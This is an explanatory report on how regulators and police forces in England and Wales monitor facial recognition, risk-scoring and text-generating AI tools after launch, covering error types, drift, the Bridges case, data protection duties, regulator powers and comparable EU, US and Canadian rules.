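# Regulators' Guidance for Monitoring AI Tools in Policing and Justice

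## The tools in use and why testing before launch is not enough

Police forces, prosecutors, courts and prisons use artificial intelligence (AI) to match faces, estimate who is likely to reoffend, transcribe interviews and draft documents. Testing a tool before launch shows how it performs under test conditions. Monitoring means checking the tool repeatedly in real use to see whether it still performs as well and whether staff are using it properly.

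A regulator is a body with a public remit to set standards for, inspect or sanction the organisations using a tool, and it can publish guidance on how to do this checking. The guidance has to work for both the operating body and its delivery team. The operating body is the police force, court service, prison service or prosecutor that uses the tool and answers for its use. The delivery team is the people inside that organisation who buy, configure, run and support the tool day to day. In England and Wales these people are spread across many organisations. According to the government factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), there are 43 police forces, and each chief officer decides when and how to use AI in their own force.

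### Three families of tool

Facial recognition software compares an image of a face with stored images of known people and gives each comparison a similarity score. The match threshold is the score above which the software returns a possible match.

Retrospective facial recognition uses images already recorded by CCTV, a phone, a dashcam or a video doorbell. Forces search for the face in the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The software lists the most similar faces, a trained operator checks them by eye, and an investigating officer decides what to do with any match the operator confirms. Police run more than 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025).

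Live facial recognition checks people walking past a camera against a watchlist. When the system produces an alert, an officer on the street decides whether to stop the person. Thirteen of the 43 forces were using it in March 2026. South Wales and Gwent police also have a phone app that lets an officer photograph someone they are already dealing with to check who the person is.

Risk-scoring tools work on records instead of images. They combine facts about a person, such as past offences, into a number or band that estimates how likely the person is to reoffend, be harmed or miss court. The civil liberties group Statewatch reported in *England and Wales* that West Yorkshire Police use a tool called Corvus IOM Case to score people's likelihood of reoffending, and that Lincolnshire Police use one called CESIUM to flag children at risk of exploitation. The officer, prison or probation worker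 who manages the person sees the score and decides how closely to supervise them, or whether to offer help. Some tools are hard to classify. Avon and Somerset Police describe their Qlik Sense software as mainly a way to visualise demand and trends, but researchers have catalogued it under risk prediction.

The third family produces text. Some tools transcribe speech. Others use general-purpose AI, a model that can do many tasks by following written instructions, to produce summaries, translations, draft witness statements or lists of interview questions. Police also use AI to transcribe and sort calls to 101, the non-emergency number. *Launch of PoliceAI a new national centre for AI in policing* describes large pilots, in up to ten forces, of tools that help officers sort, disclose and summarise digital evidence. An officer is supposed to check the text before it enters a case file. A prosecutor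 may then rely on it when deciding whether to charge someone, often without having heard the original recording or read the full document.

### How many tools there are

Until recently nobody had a single list of these tools. PROBabLE Futures, a four-year research project that Northumbria University leads with five other universities, has now built one as an interactive map. In June 2026 the map held 70 tools. Northumbria University counted 27 as live and around 34 as in trial or pilot, and 52% came from commercial suppliers.

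*Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team made an earlier version of the map, which had 58 tools. They divided the justice system into eight stages, from community policing to probation, and searched public sources such as force websites, suppliers' pages and university evaluations. To check entries and find tools they had missed, they then interviewed 16 people: nine police officers from seven forces, two legal practitioners, two people from industry and three from regulators or oversight bodies. They included only tools that learn from data, so the count leaves out scores built by hand from fixed rules.

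Each tool gets one entry, however many forces use it. A small experiment in one force counts the same as a product in daily use across the country, so the total of 70 gives little idea of how many people the tools affect.

It is also unclear how many of the tools are in trials. Northumbria reported 34, but Statewatch, using the same map, reported 27, with more than a dozen others labelled experimental or unknown. Northumbria most likely counted experiments as pilots, since the earlier version of the map had about seven experimental tools, which matches the difference.

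Tools that generate text or other content are the fastest-growing part of the map. They rose from about 15 of the 58 tools (26%) in the earlier version to 28 of 70 (40%) in June 2026. Better searching may account for some of that rise.

Most of the tools are used early in the criminal justice process. In the earlier version, 44 of the 58 tools were used in community policing and offender management and 43 in investigation. Only two were used at the charging stage, one at trial and none in sentencing, while prisons and probation had six each, all involving prediction. Taka and colleagues suggested that this may reflect greater caution close to the decisions that matter most. That may be right, but the team spoke to only two legal practitioners, so they were less likely to hear about tools in the courts. Tools used early can also affect later decisions, because a summary that an officer makes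 during an investigation can shape the charge and the trial.

The map certainly misses some tools, so its count of seventy is best read as a minimum. The researchers could include only what organisations had published or interviewees told them. Several people refused or ignored interview requests, and many forces had no representative.

Some of the mapped tools, such as software that searches video, fall outside the three families. Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026) describes an early trial in which software processed 800 hours of footage from a kidnapping case in three hours. The appeal to forces is clear, but the software is difficult to monitor because nobody is going to watch all 800 hours to find out what it missed.

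### Two kinds of error and who bears them

A false positive occurs when a tool reports something that isn't so, and a false negative occurs when it fails to report something that was there. In policing and justice, the two errors usually harm different people.

| Family | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | The system returns the wrong person, who may face a stop or an arrest. | The system misses someone it should have found. A suspect stays free, or a missing child stays missing. |
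| Risk scores | Someone who would not have reoffended gets a high score, and closer supervision or less freedom with it. | Someone who goes on to cause harm gets a low score, and the victim bears the cost. |
| Text tools | The text includes something nobody said, and a suspect may face a charge because of it. | The text leaves out something a person did say. The loser may be the victim or the defendant, depending on what went missing. |

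Evdoxia Taka told Statewatch that a generative tool could affect charging decisions by adding content to a witness statement that makes a weak case look stronger.

An operating body that uses facial recognition or risk scores can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. If a force raises the match threshold for facial recognition, fewer innocent people set off an alert, but more wanted people go undetected. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested the live system that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use. It found that the system had an 89% chance of identifying someone on the watchlist, so it would miss about one in nine. The chance of a false alert was at worst 1 in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000 images.

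Some errors are also easier to find than others. An innocent person whom police stop in the street can complain, but when a camera fails to recognise a wanted person, there is no alert to record. During a pilot in Croydon, south London, the Metropolitan Police scanned almost half a million faces and reported one false alert. The laboratory's worst-case rate would have produced about 80. Statewatch's *England* pointed out that the force had not released the full evaluation. Even if the reported figure is right, it does not show how many people on the watchlist the cameras missed.

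### Why a tool can pass its tests and fail later

A delivery team records a tool's performance before or at launch as a baseline for comparing later results. The baseline describes one version of the software, at one setting, used on one kind of data for one purpose, with a particular group of staff reading the results. All of these can change after launch.

Drift is a change over time in the data a tool receives, or in the relation between those data and the truth, that can make the tool less accurate. In a clear example of the first kind, a software fault at Police Scotland caused its systems to save custody photographs below the recommended minimum size and then compress them, making them unsuitable for facial searches, as Futurescot reported in *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland*. A "sizeable portion" of the images from 2019 to 2024 were unusable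 for facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*. The fault was outside the matching software, so a test of that software alone would not have found it.

A supplier can also replace the software. Forces in England and Wales will be able to move to a new algorithm for retrospective searches from 2027, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). In tests, the current algorithm found the right person in 99% of searches where that person was in the database, but in some circumstances it was more likely to wrongly include people from certain demographic groups in its results. The Home Office has had the replacement tested and describes it as highly accurate and without bias. Even if the replacement is better, a force that switches will need a new baseline,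 because its existing error figures were measured on the old software.

Sometimes people change a tool's settings without changing its software. The National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant differences in the live system's performance by age, gender or ethnicity "at the settings police use", and this finding applies only to those settings. The log *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) gives a match threshold of 0.64 for police deployments at Holyhead. If an officer lowered the threshold to catch more people, the system would produce more alerts, and the published result might no longer hold.

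A new use raises a different problem, because the tool may still be as accurate as before. The 2025 factsheet describes a watchlist as a list of people wanted by the police, but forces also use live facial recognition to check on registered sex offenders, many of whom are not wanted for anything. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used it to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. For the other 79, the match could be correct even if the stop found no breach. Testing accuracy can't show whether this is a good use of the tool.

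The last reason is that staff come to rely too much on a tool. In November 2026 His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces, reported on retrospective facial recognition. It found that some investigators did not know a match is intelligence (a lead to follow up) rather than evidence. In a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. The PROBabLE Futures team found that the safeguard police and ministers cite most often, that a person always makes the decision, often exists in name only.

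Better software may not help with this. The Northumbria researchers warned that as a tool gets close to perfect, people may stop checking its output and miss its rare errors. The danger grows when one tool feeds another. Suppose a transcription tool gets 95 in 100 passages right, and a second tool summarises the transcript with the same success rate. If their errors are independent, only about 90 in 100 passages come through both steps correct, and an officer who reads only the summary cannot tell which ones.

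### The work after launch

Forces do sometimes catch these problems themselves. Essex Police paused its live facial recognition deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). To do this reliably, an operating body has five jobs, and each depends on the ones before it:

1. List the tools that are running, with the version, settings, purpose and owner of each.
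2. Measure their errors and compare the results with the baseline.
3. Notice problems that the measurements miss, for example through complaints or the doubts of staff.
4. Decide what to do. An action trigger helps here: a monitoring result, fixed in advance, that obliges someone to review, retest or pause the tool.
5. Correct the tool, and also the cases it has already touched.

Several public bodies have a part in this. In its own 2025 factsheet the government calls the oversight of facial recognition "fragmented". The main bodies in England and Wales are:

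- The Home Office is the government department for policing.
- The Ministry of Justice is the department for courts, prisons and probation.
- The Crown Prosecution Service prosecutes criminal cases and makes the charging decision in the more serious ones.
- The National Police Chiefs' Council brings together the heads of the police forces.
- The College of Policing writes national guidance for police.
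- PoliceAI, the national centre for AI in policing, opened in June 2026 as part of the College and tests tools for forces.
- The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) covers the use of personal data.
- The Equality and Human Rights Commission covers equality and human rights law.
- HMICFRS inspects how well police forces work.
- The Independent Office for Police Conduct deals with the conduct of police officers.
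- The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner covers police use of DNA, fingerprints and surveillance cameras.
- The Forensic Science Regulator covers the quality of forensic science.

The Home Office announced in November 2026 that it would add an independent watchdog for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies.

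## What existing rules require and who can enforce them

No statute in England and Wales specifically requires a police force to monitor its AI tools. Statewatch reports that police use of AI has no specific legal basis. In the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025), ministers argued that facial recognition does have a legal basis, but called it a "patchwork" and conceded that it was difficult to understand. A Croydon resident would have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and the force's own policies and impact assessments to understand the rules for the cameras on their high street.

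The duty to keep checking a tool comes from general laws on equality and personal data. These laws bind every body that operates a tool, and a court or regulator can act on a breach. Details such as who should check the tool and when come mostly from advice, which a force can depart from without breaking the law. A few documents have a status between law and advice. For instance, the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 requires police forces to have regard to the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice. A force that ignores the code commits no offence, but a court can take the failure into account.

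### The equality duty and the Bridges case

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. The duty concerns how a body reaches its decisions, so a police force can comply with it and still adopt a tool that affects groups unequally, provided it looked into the effects properly and weighed them. However, other parts of the Act prohibit discrimination itself.

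The leading case on police technology is *Bridges v South Wales Police*. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's trials of live facial recognition after it used the cameras near him on a shopping street in 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in 2018. He lost in the High Court, but in August 2020 the Court of Appeal found for him on three of his five grounds. It held that the force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, that its data protection impact assessment was deficient, and that it had breached the equality duty.

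South Wales Police argued that nobody had shown the software to be biased. The judges thought this missed the purpose of the duty, which is to make a public body find out what it might otherwise overlook. They described the duty as continuing and impossible to delegate, and held that a body without the information it needs must get it. The force had never tried to check, directly or through an independent party, whether the software had an unacceptable bias by race or sex. The supplier would not disclose the software's training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court could see why a company might refuse, but the refusal did not release the force from its duty.

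The force also pointed out that an officer always looked at an alert before anyone approached the person. The court did not think this was enough, because people also misidentify faces.

Part of the case concerned monitoring. An officer had looked at the sex and ethnicity of the people who set off alerts and seen no sign of bias. But the system deleted the images of everyone else, as privacy required, so the force did not know how many women or Black people had walked past. Without those totals, it could not calculate an error rate for any group. The court did not criticise the deletion, but it did not accept that the alert figures settled whether the system was biased.

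*Bridges* has limits as a basis for monitoring. The court did not find the software biased, set an interval for testing, or say how large a difference between groups would be acceptable. It declared that the force had acted unlawfully but did not ban the technology. Still, if the duty is continuing and includes getting the necessary information, a force can hardly rely for years on a test of an older version of the software. The Home Office seems to read the duty similarly, since it says in its consultation that forces have to "understand any bias in the technologies they are using".

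### What data protection law adds

Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 applies when police, prosecutors, prisons and courts use personal data for law enforcement. An operating body would struggle to comply with it without some monitoring, even though it was not written with AI in mind. The ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* lists what the law already requires of police use of biometrics. The use must be strictly necessary, proportionate and effective, and there should be no less intrusive way to achieve the same result. It must also be transparent, secure and accurate. The ICO interprets accuracy to include taking appropriate steps to identify and eliminate bias.

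The word "effective" matters because, when a facial recognition system stops finding the people it is meant to find, the force loses part of its justification for scanning everyone else, even if the system produces no false alerts. A force that counts only false alerts would not notice this failure.

Several other provisions of Part 3 bear on a tool after launch:

- The operating body must be able to demonstrate that it complies, and must review and update its safeguards where necessary.
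- It must carry out an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights.
- It must keep logs of who consulted or disclosed data in its automated systems, and when. These logs can later show who ran a search.
- It must, as far as possible, separate data based on fact from data based on personal assessment. A risk score that a later reader takes for a fact is the kind of confusion this rule should prevent.
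- If it passes on data and then learns that they were wrong, it must tell the recipient without delay. A transcript that a force has sent to a prosecutor would be an example.

Part 3 also has safeguards for significant decisions that a machine makes alone, including a right to contest them. Forces have usually been able to say that the safeguards do not apply because an officer makes the decision. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the safeguards apply unless a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. An operating body whose staff approve nearly everything a tool suggests may now find it harder to show that the safeguards don't apply, and it would need records of how often staff disagree with the tool.

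### The College of Policing's advice on monitoring

The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* (2025), first published in June 2025, is the nearest thing police forces have to a national standard for this work. It covers tools that a force has adopted as part of normal business, and it contains these items:

1. The force should keep testing the tool periodically, to see whether unwanted patterns or biases have crept in.
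2. It should appoint a product manager to watch for drift, keep track of the weaknesses that earlier testing found, and make sure that the measures against them still hold.
3. It should set action triggers. When a result reaches one, staff should review the tool, retest and retrain it, and refer it back to the force's ethics committee.
4. Even if no result reaches a trigger, the force should retrain and retest at regular intervals, with the frequency and extent depending on the risk.
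5. If a supplier licenses the tool to the force, staff should watch for upgrades and other changes that could affect performance or compliance.
6. The force needs a contingency plan in case it finds an unacceptable risk, and should work out in advance what stopping the tool would do to other systems.
7. It needs a way to escalate complaints about the tool, from its own staff and from the public.
8. Officers and staff should know the tool's limits and the data behind its output, so that they do not rely on it too much and can explain their decisions. The College suggests building reminders into the tool itself, such as a note that an answer may be unreliable.
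9. Force policy should set the level of human oversight and quality checking for each tool, and say who can decide to deploy it. High-risk uses such as live facial recognition need expert legal advice.

The College holds chief constables ultimately responsible for the safety and integrity of the technology they buy and authorise. Individual officers remain responsible for following the law and for judging when to depart from a tool's recommendations.

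Most of this is sensible, and the advice on planning for a shutdown goes further than many rules abroad. The item on retraining is odd because a force that licenses a commercial product usually can't retrain it. If the supplier retrains it, the force needs a new baseline. The College also leaves forces to choose their own measures, intervals and triggers, so two forces with the same software could both follow the advice while one tested every month and the other every three years.

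The College can issue statutory codes, which chief officers must have regard to, but this page is only guidance. It recommends that forces report problems to their own ethics committees and does not recommend telling any regulator. A court might still consider the guidance, and after *Bridges*, a force that had ignored national advice on checking for bias would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable steps.

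There is some reason to doubt that forces follow this kind of advice. Statewatch reported that William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, said forces were acquiring technology "without fully understanding the capabilities", and that his office had found no evidence of forces following the national decision-making model for buying it. That model covers buying rather than monitoring, but a force that skips the checks before purchase has no baseline to monitor against.

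### Who can check, and what they can order

The ICO has the widest powers. It can demand information, carry out a compulsory audit, order an organisation to change its practices through an enforcement notice, and impose a fine. In October 2026 it gave the Metropolitan Police a reprimand and an enforcement notice over privacy failings linked to Auror, a platform for reporting retail crime (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak*). The case shows that the ICO will act against a large force, but because it concerned a data leak, it doesn't show how the ICO would deal with a tool whose error rate had risen. The ICO has no power over a court acting in its judicial capacity, which would matter if judges began to use AI in their decisions.

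The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the equality duty. It can assess whether a public body has complied and issue a compliance notice, which it can ask a court to enforce. It can also intervene in other people's cases, and in August 2025 it got permission to do so in a judicial review of the Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition, Computer Weekly reported. Members of the public can enforce the duty only through judicial review, which takes money and persistence, and Bridges had the support of the campaign group Liberty.

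HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, can enter police premises and see documents, so it can observe how staff use a tool. Its November 2026 inspection of retrospective facial recognition revealed problems that no laboratory test would have found. According to Bot Mutiny, users had uploaded blurred images and images with several faces, and forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. The inspectorate can make recommendations, and the local body that oversees the force must publish a response, but the inspectorate cannot order a force to stop using a tool.

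The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner encourages police forces to follow the Surveillance Camera Code and reviews how they do so. He cannot inspect a camera system or penalise a force for how it uses one, so on cameras he is closer to an adviser than a regulator. He has stronger legal powers in his separate role overseeing DNA and fingerprints.

The Forensic Science Regulator has strong powers over a narrow field. The regulator can investigate a force and issue a compliance notice when the force's forensic work poses a substantial risk to the criminal justice system. These powers cover the quality of DNA and fingerprint evidence. No regulator has equivalent powers over facial images, and the Home Office acknowledged that the rules on them leave more to police discretion, without specific statutory oversight. Facial recognition matches also tend to stay outside the forensic rules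 because they count only as leads, although police can detain someone on a wrong lead before any forensic evidence exists.

### How far the ICO's audits have got

The ICO is the only regulator that has audited police facial recognition force by force. It started with South Wales and Gwent and published the results in August 2025. Biometric Update's *ICO 'encouraged' by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law* quotes the ICO's finding of "a high level of assurance", the top grade on its four-point scale, about the two forces' processes and procedures. The ICO (2025) made clear that this was not approval for other forces, and planned more audits.

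The ICO next audited Leicestershire Police, examining its retrospective facial recognition searches because the force had no live cameras. It gave the force the second-highest grade, "reasonable", and recommended better technical training for staff, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The force had been using the technology since a trial in 2015, about ten years before its first published audit of this kind. The ICO also audited Essex Police, which had already paused its live cameras.

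The ICO published *Facial recognition in law enforcement*, a report with lessons for all forces, on 18 August 2026, after telling Computer Weekly to expect it in spring. By August it had audited five forces, and Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* describes the results as mixed. Muncaster's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (2026) reports that compliance was better for live facial recognition than for retrospective searches. The ICO wanted clearer senior oversight and training, better records of where data came from and who received them, and limits on how long forces kept the images they searched with. It also wanted forces to check that their systems were accurate and to reduce the risk of bias.

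The Court of Appeal had already spelled out that last duty six years earlier. Live systems probably did better because street cameras attract protests, press coverage and lawsuits, while desk searches do not. But forces run thousands of retrospective searches every month, so the weaker practice may well affect more investigations.

The audits covered five of 43 forces, which is a start. The number of forces using live facial recognition rose from ten in December 2025 to thirteen in March 2026, and the ICO noted that many of the newcomers had never used it in public before. The audits looked at whether forces had good procedures, not how often the software was wrong. They also covered only facial recognition, so a force could have received the top grade while using a risk score or a summarising tool that no regulator had looked at.

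### What falls between the regulators

An episode in late 2025 shows that a serious finding can fail to reach a regulator. Tests by the National Physical Laboratory had found demographic bias in the algorithm that police forces use to search the Police National Database. By 4 December the Home Office had reported that the tests had led to changes in operators' training and informed the department's plans for upgrades. A day later, in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said that the ICO had learned of the bias only the week before. She called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

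This silence does not appear to have broken any rule. An operating body must report a personal data breach to the ICO, normally within 72 hours, but the law defines a breach as a security failure, such as data loss or unauthorised access, which does not cover a biased search result. The equality duty obliges a force to look for bias, but not to report what it finds. A force can therefore discover that a tool is getting worse without having a general duty to tell anyone outside the force.

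The regulators' remits also leave gaps. The ICO covers personal data, the equality commission covers discrimination and the Forensic Science Regulator covers evidence. If a transcription tool made more mistakes equally for everyone, the equality commission would have little reason to act. The ICO could treat the mistakes as inaccurate personal data, but it would probably have to wait for a complaint. The defendant would have to notice the error before complaining, and might never have seen the recording.

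Prosecutors, prisons and courts receive less attention than the police. HMICFRS inspects police forces, and other inspectorates cover prosecutors, prisons and probation. An error in a police summary can therefore occur within one inspectorate's remit and affect a charging decision within another's.

### The plan for a new regulator

The government proposed a new regulator in the December 2025 consultation, describing it as a "one stop shop". The new body would absorb the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator, although the government did not plan to change how forensic science is regulated. Of the five bodies the Home Office named as currently overseeing police facial recognition, only the biometrics commissioner would join the merger. Police forces would therefore still answer to the ICO, the equality commission, the inspectorate and the Independent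 Office for Police Conduct.

The consultation listed a dozen possible powers. The new regulator might demand information from forces, issue compliance notices, name forces that broke the rules, take complaints from anyone and seek a court injunction against a dangerous use. It might also set rules on testing for bias before and during a technology's use. Together these powers would fill much of the gap that the National Physical Laboratory episode exposed, because the regulator could ask every force for the same test results each year and compare them.

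The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *BSCC Response to Home Office Consultation* calls the present arrangements "overly complex and difficult to interpret". Webster, the commissioner, has since said that a single body should help simplify them, even though it would absorb his office. Local Government Lawyer's *LGA calls for consolidated legal safeguards for police use of facial recognition* reports that the Local Government Association backed a single legal framework and warned that public trust and local accountability were at risk without clearer national rules.

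The ICO made the most detailed case for caution. It did not object in principle to merging the two offices, but it assumed it would keep its own role. It warned that two regulators with power over the same cameras could reach contradictory decisions. A police force might satisfy the new body's code and still break data protection law. The ICO preferred putting the rules in legislation, so that every regulator would apply the same ones. If the government chose codes of practice instead, the ICO wanted ministers to write them and Parliament to approve them. It added that weaker oversight of police data could lead the EU to withdraw its finding that UK data protection is adequate, which would make it harder for British police to exchange data with European forces.

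The risk the ICO describes is real, although the ICO has an interest in protecting its own remit. The Home Office proposed giving the new body power to investigate possible breaches of data protection and equality law, which other regulators already enforce.

Other respondents cared more about what the rules would cover than who would enforce them. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, asked for a framework defined by what a tool is used for. It would cover tools that classify or profile people as well as those that identify them, and would apply to bodies such as local councils and the tax authority as well as the police. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* argued that a well-run regulator would not settle whether police should scan crowds at all. It called for prohibiting facial recognition in most cases, with statutory oversight of any remaining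 uses.

The government had promised to respond within 12 weeks of the consultation closing in February 2026, but did not do so until 4 November. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) commits the government to a new statutory framework and an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The framework will cover other public bodies as well as law enforcement, which is wider than the original proposal. In extreme cases, the new body could seek a court injunction to stop a force using a technology. The Home Office announced the same day that the government itself will write the statutory code of practice in consultation with the new regulator, which is close to what the ICO had asked for.

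The Home Office did not treat the consultation's 1,261 online replies and 588 email replies as representative of the public, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The same article reports that, under the plan, systems should be reviewed on a continuing basis. The government has not yet explained who would review them or how often.

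Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but found much of it undefined. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), dated 17 November, he asked what meaningful oversight would look like in practice, which safeguards would be in the Act and which only in the code, and whether the new body would have the money and expertise it needed. He was still waiting for the government to introduce the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the framework. On 25 November the Home Affairs Committee opened a broader inquiry into police technology (*New inquiry*, 2026). For now, forces have the same duties and regulators as when the consultation began.

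Even once the law is passed, it may not cover two of the main types of tool. The consultation was about technologies that recognise people, infer things from their bodies and movements, or recognise objects. Software that scores someone from past police records and tools that draft witness statements do none of these things. The framework is meant to allow for new technologies, so Parliament could add these tools later. Until then, the equality duty, data protection law and the College's advice will have to cover them.

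### How the EU, the United States and Canada handle monitoring

The EU's AI Act, the most specific of the foreign rules, divides duties between the organisation that uses a tool (the "deployer") and the company that supplies it (the "provider"). The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include remote facial recognition, many tools that assess the risk of someone offending, and some tools that help judges research and interpret the facts and the law. A simple transcription tool would probably not qualify. The Act largely prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, as Muncaster notes, with exceptions for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

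Under Article 26, the deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the market surveillance authority (the regulator for this purpose) and suspend use. If it identifies a serious incident, it must tell the provider immediately and then the authority. For retrospective facial recognition, police must also send the authorities a yearly report on their use of it.

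Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, including data from deployers. Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the authority, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a series of wrongful arrests caused by a biased system could count as one.

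Rules like these would probably have brought the regulator in much earlier over the bias in the UK's national database. But the police have an exception, because neither the deployer's nor the provider's monitoring duty covers sensitive operational data, meaning data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. A force should not have to send a supplier the details of a live investigation, but the details of a case often reveal why a tool failed. A force could presumably still share error totals with the names and circumstances removed, but the Act leaves it considerable room to withhold information.

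None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists by purpose, including policing and justice, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products.

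In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Many law enforcement uses are presumed to be high-impact. An agency must test such a tool before using it, then monitor it through testing and periodic human review for changes in the tool, its data or its setting. The Biden administration memorandum that M-25-21 replaced required human review at least once a year, but M-25-21 sets no interval.

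The American rule is stricter about noncompliance than the rules in England and Wales, where a regulator or claimant has to make the case for stopping a tool. A federal agency that fails to comply must stop using the tool until it meets the requirements, unless it can justify a waiver from its chief AI officer, who must report the waiver to the budget office. The weakness is that this officer works for the agency. The memorandum also does not apply to city and state police, who do most of the policing in the United States.

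Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments that use a system to make or support an administrative decision about a person. Before launch, a department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels, and publishes the result. After launch, it must monitor outcomes on a schedule and revise the assessment when the system's functions or scope change. This requirement to revise the assessment would suit British policing, where a force may buy a tool for one purpose and then use it for another. But the directive does not cover provincial or municipal police, and a lead in a criminal investigation might not count as an administrative decision.

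None of these rules sets an error rate at which an operating body must stop using a tool.

| Rule | Who must monitor | How often | Whom they tell | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality duty, Great Britain | The public body using the tool | Continuing, with no set interval | Nobody routinely | Judicial review, or a compliance notice from the equality commission |
| Data protection law, UK | The operating body | Reviews safeguards where necessary | The ICO, for security breaches | An enforcement notice or a fine |
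| College of Policing advice, England and Wales | A product manager in the force | At intervals that depend on risk, and when a result reaches an action trigger | The force's ethics committee | Review, retesting and retraining, with no legal penalty |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The deployer and the provider | Throughout the tool's use | Each other and the market surveillance authority | Suspension if the tool presents a risk, an investigation by the provider after a serious incident, and possible fines |
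| US memorandum M-25-21 | The federal agency | Periodically | The agency's chief AI officer, and the budget office about waivers | The agency stops using the tool until it complies or has a waiver |
| Canadian directive | The federal department | On a schedule the department sets | The public, through the published assessment | Measures by the Treasury Board, and a route of appeal for the person affected |

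## Knowing what is running, who owns it and what has changed

The rules on monitoring assume that an operating body knows which AI tools it has. It can't get that information from central government. According to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *National Crime Agency and Police*, the Home Office holds no central record of individual forces' contracts or suppliers because chief constables make their own buying decisions. The PROBabLE Futures map also doesn't show which version of a tool a force runs or at what settings.

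Each operating body therefore has to keep its own list. The College of Policing's *Deciding when to use AI* (2025) advises forces to keep a central register of the AI they buy and use. It adds that the National Police Chiefs' Council has asked every force to appoint an AI lead, who could be the single contact for suppliers and for colleagues who want to buy a tool. A single contact would help keep the register complete, because a department that buys its own software may not think to report it.

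Surrey Police and Sussex Police already require more. Under their *Artificial Intelligence Policy (Surrey and Sussex)* (2026), every AI tool must have an entry in an asset inventory that gives its approved use and owner. The forces must also keep a register of their AI systems, the resulting decisions and how staff assessed bias, so that they can answer freedom of information requests. Two separate lists can easily become inconsistent, so a single list that serves both purposes would be safer.

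### What to record about each tool

Neither document sets out every field a reviewer would need. A fuller entry would contain the following:

| Field | What to record | What a reviewer can find out later |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The product, the supplier, the teams that use it and the systems that feed it data | Which teams a fault affected, and whether it began in another system |
| Owner | The job title, the person in the job and the date they took over | Who was responsible when something went wrong |
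| Approved use | The task, the data staff may enter and the decisions the output may support | Whether staff used the tool for something nobody had assessed |
| Version | The software version and the date it went live | Whether results changed when the software did |
| Settings | The match threshold, the risk bands or the standing instructions to a general-purpose model | Whether someone changed the tool's behaviour without changing the software |
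| Baseline | The results before or at launch, with the test material, version and settings behind them | Whether the tool has become less accurate |
| Output log | Where the log is, how far back it goes and who can read it | Which cases a fault touched |

When a value in the inventory changes, staff should add the new one with a date and keep the old one, so that someone reviewing an arrest from last year can see the match threshold in use at the time.

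The owner should be able to stop the tool, or to reach someone who can at short notice. Deciding whether the force should use the tool at all is a separate job, which remains with the chief constable under the College of Policing's *Governance* (2025). Acting on an output is also separate. Liberty's campaign page *Demand Limits on Police AI* calls for a named, accountable person behind every AI-assisted decision. Hundreds of officers may use one tool, so that name has to come from the output log rather than the inventory.

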